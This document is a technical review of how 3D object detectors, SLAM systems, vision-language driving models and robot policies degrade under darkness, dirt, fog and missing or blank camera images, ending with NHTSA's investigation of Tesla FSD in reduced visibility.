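RR_i = (NDS_i,1 + NDS_i,2 + NDS_i,3) ÷ (3 × NDS_clean)

Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) measures how many objects the detector finds and how few false detections it makes. The other half measures how accurately it estimates the position, size, direction, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds.

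The table averages the published resilience rates of 22 detectors. Twelve of them place objects on the overhead map without explicitly estimating depth, while the other ten first estimate the depth at every pixel.

| Corruption | No depth estimate | Depth estimate | Lowest and highest of all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 88% | 69% | 54% and 96% |
| Darkness | 54% | 34% | 12% and 66% |
| Missing cameras | 65% | 66% | 53% and 71% |
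| Missing frames | 59% | 55% | 48% and 65% |

Keeping 65% of the score with 39% of the images is less of a success than it seems, because half of the score depends only on objects that the detector finds. An object hidden by a missing camera doesn't affect that half. DETR3D, one of the detectors without a depth estimate, scores 0.422 on clean images, of which 0.173 comes from finding objects. If it found only 39% as many objects and judged them as accurately as before, it would keep about 75% of its score, but it kept only 68%. The detector therefore did not make up for the missing views at all, and its output for the remaining views may have got worse.

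A lower detection score also doesn't show how much more often a car would crash. To measure that, a tester has to feed the errors into a driving program. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using thousands of simulated intersection crossings. They found that blind regions and missed detections both significantly raised the odds of a collision.

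Changing the brightness did far less harm than removing images, although the shifts were large. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists brightness shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest is about 16 times 8/255, a common limit for pixel-level attacks, yet DETR3D kept 95% of its score on average. Motion blur changed the overall distribution of pixel values much less, but DETR3D kept only 63% of its score. The paper's benchmark, RoboBEV, didn't include pixel-level attacks, so its results can't show whether darkness and missing cameras cause different errors from those attacks.

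Darkness did the most harm of the four corruptions in the table. The listed brightness factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If they apply to stored pixel values, they correspond to about 22%, 13% and 7% of the original light. The 2024 paper lists no setting for sensor noise, so real night images might be even harder.

### Why wrong distances do so much damage

A camera image shows the direction of a car but not its distance. A detector that estimates depth uses the estimate to place objects on the overhead map. If a car is 40 metres away and the detector estimates 25, it places the car 15 metres too close, even if it recognises the car perfectly. The other detectors start with candidate positions in space, look up the matching points in the images, and check whether an object is there.

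Xie and colleagues measured how much the depth estimates of one detector, BEVDepth, changed under each corruption. They changed most in snow and darkness, which also lowered its detection score the most. The averages in the table fit the idea that changes in the depth estimates lower the score. Detectors that estimate depth did much worse than those that don't when the light changed, but about equally well when cameras were missing. This makes sense, because a missing camera doesn't affect the distances estimated from the other cameras.

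But the two groups also differ in image size and pretraining. Nine of the ten detectors with a depth estimate used images of 704×256 pixels, an eighth as many pixels as the full images that many of the others used. Most of them also started without pretraining on a related task. When Xie and colleagues pretrained one of them, BEVDet, its resilience in darkness rose from 29% to 37%. Among the detectors without a depth estimate, the only one that lacked pretraining was the worst in darkness, at 43%. The type of image-reading network mattered too, as BEVDet kept 29% of its score in darkness when built on ResNet-50 but only 12% when built on a Swin transformer.

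Depth estimation is therefore a likely cause of the gap but probably not the only one. A fairer test would compare two detectors that have the same image size, pretraining and image-reading network and differ only in whether they estimate depth.

### Remembering earlier frames

Many of these detectors also use earlier frames. This should help most when a single frame is missing, since the same camera captured nearly the same scene a moment before. When a camera stays off, its last image soon goes out of date. In examples from Xie and colleagues, the detector BEVFormer still predicted objects in a view with a lost frame but found none in the view of a crashed camera.

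The scores are less encouraging than these pictures. BEVFormer's larger version kept 61% of its score with missing cameras and 58% with missing frames, so its memory did not make missing frames easier to handle than missing cameras.

With memory of earlier frames, the larger BEVFormer scored slightly higher on corrupted images than without it, but lost a larger share of its clean-image score. It scored 0.517 on clean images with memory and kept 60% of this on average over all eight corruptions. Without memory, it scored 0.413 and kept 69%. Multiplying these figures gives a score on corrupted images of about 0.31 with memory and 0.29 without.

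Xie and colleagues suspect that errors build up in BEVFormer because it updates one running map with each new frame. If a bad frame corrupts the map, the error carries over into later frames. BEVerse instead uses a fixed number of recent frames, so an error eventually drops out. In the larger version of BEVerse, using earlier frames raised average resilience from 30% to 50%. However, without earlier frames, that version scored only 0.268 even on clean images, so the comparison starts from a very weak detector.

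SOLOFusion comes in three versions, which use a short history, a long history or both.

| SOLOFusion version | Clean score | Missing cameras | Missing frames | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.391 | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Long history | 0.485 | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| Both | 0.538 | 71% | 64% | 49% |

A longer history didn't help with missing cameras and increased the loss from missing frames. Combining both histories gave the best result of all 22 detectors for missing cameras, but the worst of the three versions in darkness. Xie and colleagues conclude that long and rich information from earlier frames largely helps with robustness. The total scores support this, but the table doesn't show that it holds generally for missing images.

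### What lidar and radar can replace

Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so it should make up for the two main weaknesses of cameras in the dark. Xie and colleagues tested this with BEVFusion, and the table gives its nuScenes detection score.

| Sensors | Clean | Brightness | Darkness | Missing cameras | Missing frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.108 | 0.278 | 0.226 |
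| Lidar only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Cameras and lidar | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.693 |

Darkness lowered the camera-only version's score by three-quarters and the combined version's by only 5%. But adding clean camera images to lidar raises the score by just 0.021. The combined version does well with bad images mainly because the cameras add so little to its score on this measure.

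In darkness it scored lower than lidar alone, so the dark images made its output worse. The same happened when Xie and colleagues set every pixel of every camera to zero. The combined version scored 0.680, while a version trained with lidar alone scored 0.693. A car that detected the camera failure and switched to a lidar-only model would have done slightly better than one that kept feeding black images into the combined model.

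Cameras can't replace lidar in the same way. When Xie and colleagues removed all lidar data, every combined model they tested scored zero, so they kept the data from a 90-degree area in front of the car. BEVFusion's average precision, which measures how well it finds objects and makes up half of its full score, then fell from 0.685 to 0.079. The full score fell less, from 0.714 to 0.334. A version trained only on cameras reached an average precision of 0.356 with the same six cameras and no lidar. The combined model had learned to depend so heavily on lidar that it could hardly use good camera images without it.

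The lidar worked perfectly in every test with bad images. Xie and colleagues left out snow and fog because these affect lidar as well. Mud can also hit several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues list dirt, mud and ice among the things that block a lidar's window, and note that material on a radar's cover weakens its signal. The scores therefore measure how well lidar compensates for darkness or a broken camera, but lidar would probably help less in a dust cloud or on a muddy road.

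Radar works in the dark, as lidar does, and fog affects it less. This makes it an obvious backup for cameras, but there is little evidence here of how well it fills that role. BEVCar, which lost 15% of its score in the test by Kumar and colleagues, uses radar, but they report no results for a version without it. Their scripts could help test the radar's contribution, since they can switch off one of the five radars, delete up to 99% of its measured points, or shift the points at random, with a typical error of 0.1 to 2 metres.

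### Finding a position through a dirty lens

A car or robot may also use its cameras to work out where it is. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) programs track distinctive points from frame to frame and calculate the camera's movement from how those points shift. They might be less sensitive to dirt than an object detector, since they can use any points that remain visible.

Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, simulated dirt as dark spots with soft edges, which are closer to real smudges than DeepXplore's small squares. The spots stay in the same place throughout the video, as dirt on a lens would. They then measured the error in the path that ORB-SLAM3, a well-known program, calculated from two recordings.

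| Number of spots | Driving outdoors, two cameras | Indoors, colour-and-depth camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 15 | 14.3 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 40 | 14.2 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 80 | 14.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 150 | 13.4 cm | 6.0 cm |

With 150 spots, the error rose by 1% outdoors and 484% indoors. The indoor increase was only 5 centimetres, but the starting error was very small. Outdoors, 15 spots did slightly more harm than 150, so differences this small probably depend on where the spots fell.

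Hefny and colleagues don't explain why the two recordings differ so much. In a separate test on the indoor video, the number of points that a program could match between frames fell from 207 to 115 as the dirt increased. The indoor result suggests that dirt has little effect on SLAM while enough good points remain, and that SLAM gets worse quickly after that, but one recording isn't enough to establish this.

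The effect of dirt also depended on the weather. On the outdoor recording, the heaviest rain alone raised the error by 31% and the heaviest dirt alone by 1%, but together they raised it by 45%, so testing each separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

The researchers find the point at which a program fails by repeatedly halving the range between a setting that works and one that does not. In simulated fog at night, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 0.3 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21. Testing only at fixed visibilities of 50, 20 and 10 metres would have located this jump less precisely. The method assumes a single boundary, but VeriVis found that failures under changed brightness can be scattered.

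### Faults that few tests include

Dirt, darkness and missing images are only some of the ways a camera can fail. Secci and Ceccarelli catalogued how each part of a camera can fail. Possenti and colleagues include many of these faults in their list, which also covers lidar and radar, and sort faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. In their view, public datasets concentrate on bad weather and underrepresent the other four groups.

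The table compares some of the listed faults with the two nuScenes tests described above.

| Fault | What the image shows | RoboBEV | Occluded nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck shutter or aperture | Too much or too little light | Brightness, darkness | No |
| Lost connection | Nothing | Missing cameras, missing frames | No |
| Cracked lens | Lines and scattered light | No | Scratches only |
| Dead pixels | Fixed dark or bright dots | No | No |
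| Banding | Parallel lines across the picture | No | No |
| Failed colour filter | Wrong colours | No | No |
| Unfinished colour processing | A blocky picture | No | No |
| Camera out of alignment | A normal picture of the wrong direction | No | No |

Misalignment could be especially harmful to detectors that merge images from several cameras, because they depend on the exact direction in which each camera points. If vibration turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position. The picture still looks clear, so a program that checks for dirt or darkness won't detect the problem. Possenti and colleagues consider slow drifts of this kind particularly insidious, because the system keeps working while the data from its sensors gradually become inconsistent.

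Faults can also cause or worsen each other. A crack may let moisture into the lens, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in a more complicated way than either would alone.

The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released can imitate faults from all five groups. It can also switch a fault on for a limited run of frames and record which frames are faulty, which helps test whether a car detects when a problem starts and ends. They illustrate the faults with example pictures but do not test any perception model, so their work doesn't show which neglected faults matter most.

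The results of Hefny and colleagues suggest that cracked lenses, at least, deserve more attention. On the indoor recording, a simulated crack at the highest severity raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 1 to 17 centimetres, almost three times the error with the heaviest dirt. The two severity scales are not equivalent, but the crack already raised the error to 8 centimetres at the second of its four levels, while dirt at its second level had almost no effect.

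## Driving language models and robots given dark or blank images

When every camera on a car goes black, a detector that relies on cameras finds nothing and its score collapses. A vision-language model can keep answering because it also receives a written question and can often guess the answer from the wording. If its score barely changes when mud covers the lens, the model may cope well with mud, or it may have hardly used the image even when the lens was clean.

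### Driving questions with black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench, a test that helps distinguish these cases. It has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers on nuScenes recordings. Perception questions are about the surroundings, such as whether a marked car is turning. Prediction questions are about how objects will move, planning questions are about which actions are safe, and behaviour questions are about how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go. All the behaviour questions and half of the perception questions are multiple-choice.

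The twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models trained on driving data. Each answered under 17 conditions: clear images, fifteen corruptions and completely black images. The corruptions included changed brightness, darkness with simulated sensor noise, fog, water splashes, an obstacle on the lens and missing cameras. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, scored the answers out of 100. The table gives two models' scores, with the results for the fifteen corruptions averaged.

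| Questions | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, corrupted | GPT-4o, black | Qwen2-VL-72B, clear | Qwen2-VL-72B, corrupted | Qwen2-VL-72B, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 39.5 |

GPT-4o scored about as well with black images as with clear ones, and without that test it would have looked extremely robust to the corruptions. The corruptions did hide useful information, since the scores of people who answered some of the multiple-choice questions fell from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour. Xie and colleagues report that scores without an image were close to those with clear images across tasks and models, which is too strong as a general claim because Qwen2-VL-72B's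 score on the prediction questions fell from 49 to 6.

The marks also include credit for good explanations, so accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is a cleaner measure. Random guessing would get about 33% of the perception questions and 25% of the behaviour questions right.

| Model | Perception, clear | Perception, black | Behaviour, clear | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
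| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. On perception, the first four models got no measurable benefit from the images. On behaviour, GPT-4o did no better than random guessing even with clear images, so darkness could not lower its score. People got 93.3% right on perception and 69.5% on behaviour.

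Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B did worse than random guessing on perception when the images were black, possibly because they sometimes declined to answer, which counts as an error. If so, the scoring favours guessing over declining to answer, even when the image is black.

### Where the marks came from

In DriveLM, "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to even this out, but some imbalance probably remained. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption. If the 13-billion-parameter version did the same on all the perception questions, its score of exactly 50% means "going ahead" was still the correct answer to half of them.

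The questions also contain clues. Many state the camera and the object's position in the image, and a car in the middle of the front view is probably driving straight ahead. Xie and colleagues also preferred questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, to ensure that a single frame contained enough information. But GPT-4o can guess correctly, so this choice may have favoured questions that can be answered without the image.

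Open questions are even easier to answer plausibly without a clear image, since advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene. In one example with water on the lens, Qwen2-VL listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible in the picture. It received 60 marks out of 100, including 25 for clarity and grammar. The original scene contained a red light and a cyclist, so the answer was partly right. The marks also depended on what information GPT-3.5 Turbo, the marker, was given. One answer got 86 marks when the marker had only the rubric and the correct answer, and 60 when it also had the question and a description of the object.

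### Why every occlusion test needs a blank image

Suppose 80 of 100 driving questions have the answer "going ahead". Model A always gives that answer, so it scores 80 whether the camera is clean or covered in mud. Model B uses the images and scores 95 with a clean camera and 85 with a muddy one. Model A keeps 100% of its score and model B only 89%, so a tester who compares these percentages will pick model A, even though it doesn't use the images.

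A completely black image corrects the mistake. Suppose model B also answers "going ahead" when it sees nothing, so both models score 80. The clear image was then worth 15 points to model B and nothing to model A. The useful figure is

share of the image's benefit kept = (score through mud − score with blank image) ÷ (score with clear image − score with blank image)

For model B this is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. For model A it is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, because the test did not measure the model's ability to see. Covering the lens can only remove what the image contributed, so if a model scores the same with clear and blank images, its score through mud doesn't measure how well it copes with mud. Every occlusion test therefore needs a blank-image control.

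Comparing a model's decisions on real and blank images can be misleading. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, tested vision-language models that steer simulated cars and drones, comparing their decisions on real frames with those on plain grey ones. One model seemed to depend heavily on the image, but it gave the same answer only 21% of the time when shown an identical image again, so the changes were mostly random. Another gave unreadable output for 54 of 144 grey frames but only 1 of 144 real ones, and its readable decisions did not depend on the image. Testers therefore need to repeat some identical images and count refusals and unreadable answers separately from changed decisions.

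A good driving score does not replace a control test with dark or blank images, because a program can score well without using any images. In the same highway simulator, a program that always slowed down travelled 514 metres on average and crashed in 3.1% of episodes, while a simple scripted controller that knew the exact position of every car travelled 444 metres and crashed in 37.5%.

Newer models also guess well without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. On six common benchmarks, half of them medical, four such models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and that it should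 guess. Testers should therefore keep the wording the same when they remove the image, or the control will underestimate how well a model can guess.

Models without images sometimes guess by giving the same answer to every question of a given type. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered 0 to every question of one type, which was right 51% of the time, and 3 to every question of another, which was right 43% of the time.

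Better questions remove most of this advantage. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to the 25% expected by chance on its four-choice questions when they had no video. On tests like these, a model that scores as well when the images are dimmed must still be getting information from them.

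### Telling models about the damage, or asking

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell that something was wrong with the picture. In one experiment, they mentioned the corruption in the question, for example asking about the important objects on a "snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark images and 4 points for images with an obstacle on the lens. LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 21 and 31 points, respectively. Some of its answers may have been refusals, since the researchers found that models more often said they could not determine the answer. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy hardly changed.

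Xie and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign that models are somewhat aware of the image damage but mention it only when prompted. This is plausible, but the wording of the prompt alone may have caused the doubt. A tester could check by mentioning fog in a question about a clear picture. If accuracy drops there too, the model is reacting to the word. A lower score also doesn't always mean worse behaviour, because declining to answer is right when nobody could see the answer in the picture.

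In the other experiment, the researchers asked the models directly what was wrong with the image. The smaller LLaVA-1.5, which had kept answering "going ahead", identified the weather or lighting condition 69.7% of the time. Recognising a bad image evidently did not stop it from giving its usual answer. Dirt and water were harder to identify. GPT-4o was right about weather and lighting 57% of the time but about water splashes and lens obstacles only 29% of the time.

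### Confidence in thickening fog

A car more often has a poor image than a black one. Poor images are harder to handle because the model has to judge whether they are still good enough. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added fog to 1,000 photographs using estimated distances and asked five small open models to identify a marked object from four choices. They reduced visibility in eight steps from 250 metres to 1.95 metres.

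These models used mildly degraded images well. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C correspond to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres on this scale and changed accuracy by at most 5 points. The models were not guessing at these levels, because always choosing the most common type of object would score only 29%, and their accuracy did fall to chance in the thickest fog. Accuracy was halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At that visibility, the camera receives only 1% to 3% of the light from an object 13.8 metres away, the typical distance in these photographs, compared with 37% at a visibility of 55 metres.

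Confidence did not fall with accuracy. At 1.95 metres, four of the five models still assigned an average probability of 68% to 84% to their chosen answer, but they were right about a quarter of the time. The confidence they stated in words was between 61% and 100%. If a car were set to hand over control when confidence drops, these models would not trigger the handover.

Adding a fifth choice, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better. As visibility fell, the models reached the point of choosing it half the time slightly before their accuracy had fallen halfway, at 1.1 to 1.6 times the visibility. When the choice was "I don't know", one model didn't switch to it until much of its accuracy had gone. Fauzan and Surya tested only models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. The distances in metres depend on an unverified depth estimate, but the gap between accuracy and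 confidence does not depend on that scale.

Larger models don't reliably report a missing image either. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never declined a question that came without its images. Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models too little reason to look. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. A model that ignores the image but guesses as well as possible has a higher training loss than the best model by

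H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures the uncertainty about the answer, first given only the question and then given the image as well. If the answer is "ahead" 80% of the time and "left" or "right" 10% each, the uncertainty given only the question is 0.92 bits, so even a perfectly clear image can lower the loss by at most 0.92 bits. With three equally common answers, an image could lower the loss by up to 1.58 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training does not discourage a model from inventing an answer when given one.

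One method first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows each question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and teaches the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Researchers applied it to ten base models, some of them several times with different random seeds. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of questions with black or wrong images. Afterwards they did so for 3% to 18%, and never with black images.

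The drawback was that models sometimes declined when the image was fine. Across four training runs of one model, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of proper images. A car that refused a quarter of good frames would be of little use, and the rate varied so much between runs that a single run is a poor guide to it. The method teaches a model to tell the right image from no usable image, but not to judge how much mud or darkness is too much, which would need training pictures at many levels of visibility.

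Stopping when the camera is blocked is useful only if the controller can also drive with a clear view. In one of de Curtò and colleagues' experiments, a model steering a simulated rover gave the command to stop on every step with blank images, but also on 82% of steps with real images. It reached 8 of 25 goals, while random commands reached 14. Two other models were more useful in a narrower role, voting on whether a car ahead was dangerously close. They were right on 95.6% of 272 clear simulated frames. When tied votes were passed to another controller, the two models decided the remaining 82% of frames, and their balanced accuracy, which gives danger and safety equal weight, rose from 95.4% to 97.3%.

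### Changed light and moved cameras for robot arms

Vision-language-action models take images and an instruction and output robot movements, such as picking up a cup. Guessing is harder for these models because the arm has to reach the right place. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied a set of simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways, including light and camera position. The lighting changes altered the light's colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows. The camera changes affected the third-person camera, a fixed camera that watches the robot from outside. Some robots also have a wrist camera. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

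| Model | Unchanged | Changed light | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (no wrist camera) | 76.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 97.1 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Average of all ten models | 90.6 | 61.0 | 28.5 |

On average, moving the camera lowered scores by about twice as many points as changing the light. The two kinds of change have no common scale, and some of the camera moves were large, up to twice the distance or tens of degrees around the scene. But the difference makes sense, because moving the camera shifts every object in the picture and changing the light does not. A model that has learned to reach for a certain part of the picture will therefore miss when the camera moves.

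Newer models still perform better under changed light than with a moved camera. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) completed 98.3% of tasks under changed light and 69.7% with a moved camera, and the one in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 86.8% and 60.9%. Training on varied examples can narrow this gap. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 such examples, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the same software generated the training and test variations.

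An earlier benchmark suggests that how a robot processes its images affects which changes harm it most. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested two models, PerAct and RVT, that combine colour and depth images into a three-dimensional representation of the scene. Moving the cameras did them little harm, while changing the colour of the light was among the most damaging changes. However, the cameras moved much less than in LIBERO-Plus, rotating by at most about 3 degrees if the stated angles are in radians.

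Pumacay and colleagues also tested PerAct on a real robot arm, under a spotlight that changed colour. Success rates in simulation and reality differed by less than 5% under coloured light. Across runs and tasks, simulated results correlated more closely with real ones for light colour (R² of at least 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit) than for camera position (about 0.5). These results are encouraging for simulated lighting tests, but they come from four tasks and two real-world variants of each change.

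### Black frames for robots

Fei and colleagues also ran the blank-image control. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero, so the models that did well under changed light were using their images. When only the third-person camera was black, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera explains much of the resistance to changed light, because its close view changes less. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table support this, since the one without a wrist camera lost 27 points under changed light, while the one with a wrist camera lost 11.

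The same control showed that OpenVLA-OFT ignored its instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, the model did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they changed the target, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero because the robot tended to carry out the original task. These results suggest that the relatively little harm done by rewording the instructions was not a sign of good language understanding.

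*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) compares a missing view with an outdated one. OpenVLA-OFT normally completed 97.0% of tasks.

| Camera affected | View removed | View outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | 43.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrist | 15.3% | 10.9% |

In both cases, an outdated image did slightly more harm than no image. It would pass a check for darkness or dirt, as would the view from a misaligned camera, and the arm moves according to where things used to be.

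Tests on real robots are smaller. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested an AgiBot G2 robot on four tabletop tasks, with ten trials per task and condition, and cut off its third-person camera, its wrist camera or both. A second model predicted the missing view from what the robot had seen so far, which improved success in every condition with a missing camera. A predicted view can't show an object that someone moves after the camera fails, so these results may not hold in a busy room.

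*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also tested a real robot, with the camera placed where it had not been during training. Training the model to choose consistent movements from different views raised its success on a headphone-stand task from 5 to 14 of 30 attempts. The robot closed a laptop lid, which needs less precise alignment, in all 30 attempts.

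## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The models that Fauzan and Surya tested stayed confident in fog that hid almost everything. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) faces a similar problem on public roads. It steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver supervises and takes over when needed. A driver who trusts the car may not realise that glare or dust has blinded its cameras, so the car has to detect this and warn them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the United States road safety agency, is investigating whether FSD does so in time.

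### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after finding four crashes among the reports that carmakers must file under its Standing General Order. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), and another crash involved a reported injury.

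In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of an investigation. The table compares the 2024 summary with the one that opened this stage, the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Incidents, all of them crashes | 4 | 9 |
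| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Number of injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 summary lists two injury incidents but only one injury. NHTSA may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, but the agency doesn't explain the mismatch. The number of vehicles grew by a third because the later summary includes newer model years. That number covers cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they have shown a fault.

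NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that are not among the nine. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes for part of the period.

### The alleged defect

NHTSA has narrowed its allegation. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, the alleged defect has been a failure of FSD's degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A car that drove badly in fog after warning the driver would count against Tesla under the earlier wording, but the later wording allows FSD to be unable to drive in fog as long as it detects the problem and alerts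 the driver early enough.

The investigation covers only conditions that the car can't counteract. NHTSA notes that headlights may deal with darkness, wipers with rain, and exposure compensation with some light shining into the camera. The investigation therefore mostly excludes ordinary darkness, which greatly reduced the performance of the detectors in RoboBEV.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Together, these failures are especially dangerous because FSD can't brake for a vehicle it doesn't detect, and a driver who gets no warning has less reason to look for it.

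Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA has not said that the crash prompted the update.

The agency's closing summary of the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes Tesla's own analysis, which found that the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it. That effect could have been too small to prevent a crash, such as an alert half a second earlier. By Tesla's account, the update offered no clear help in the other six.

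NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. There is less public evidence about the updated system, because in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

NHTSA can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails. If FSD detects fog, alerts the driver and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. Crash reports will therefore include many late or missing alerts even if the system works well most of the time. To estimate the failure rate, NHTSA would also need to know how often FSD drove in such conditions without crashing.

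### Distances and seconds

NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The table pairs some of them with the closest results from the image tests described in earlier sections.

| What NHTSA asks for | Nearest result from image tests |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and at which it classifies it, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Average accuracy at each severity level |
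| Error in measuring another object's relative speed in the same conditions | Part of the nuScenes detection score |
| Time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it | None from still images |
| Time from detection to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement | None from still images |
| Correct and false results of the visibility detector, with its threshold | Accuracy of dirt detectors, or how often a model declines to answer |
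| Conditions that the system can't recognise | Altered images on which a model stays confident but wrong |

For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA wants physical measurements such as visibility range or fog density. These are more useful than the numbered severity levels of most image tests because an engineer can compare them with a real road. The list of conditions for the distance measurements omits dust, although dust is one of the reasons for the investigation. NHTSA does ask how many dusty scenes Tesla's training and test data contain.

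The time intervals matter because a car keeps moving while its software and driver react. If v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under braking, then

distance needed = v × (time to detect + time to alert + driver's reaction time) + v² ÷ 2a

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, towards a stopped vehicle in a bank of fog, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If detecting the fog and alerting the driver together take one second, and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking, the car covers 105 metres before it starts to slow down and 64 metres while braking, for a total of 169 metres.

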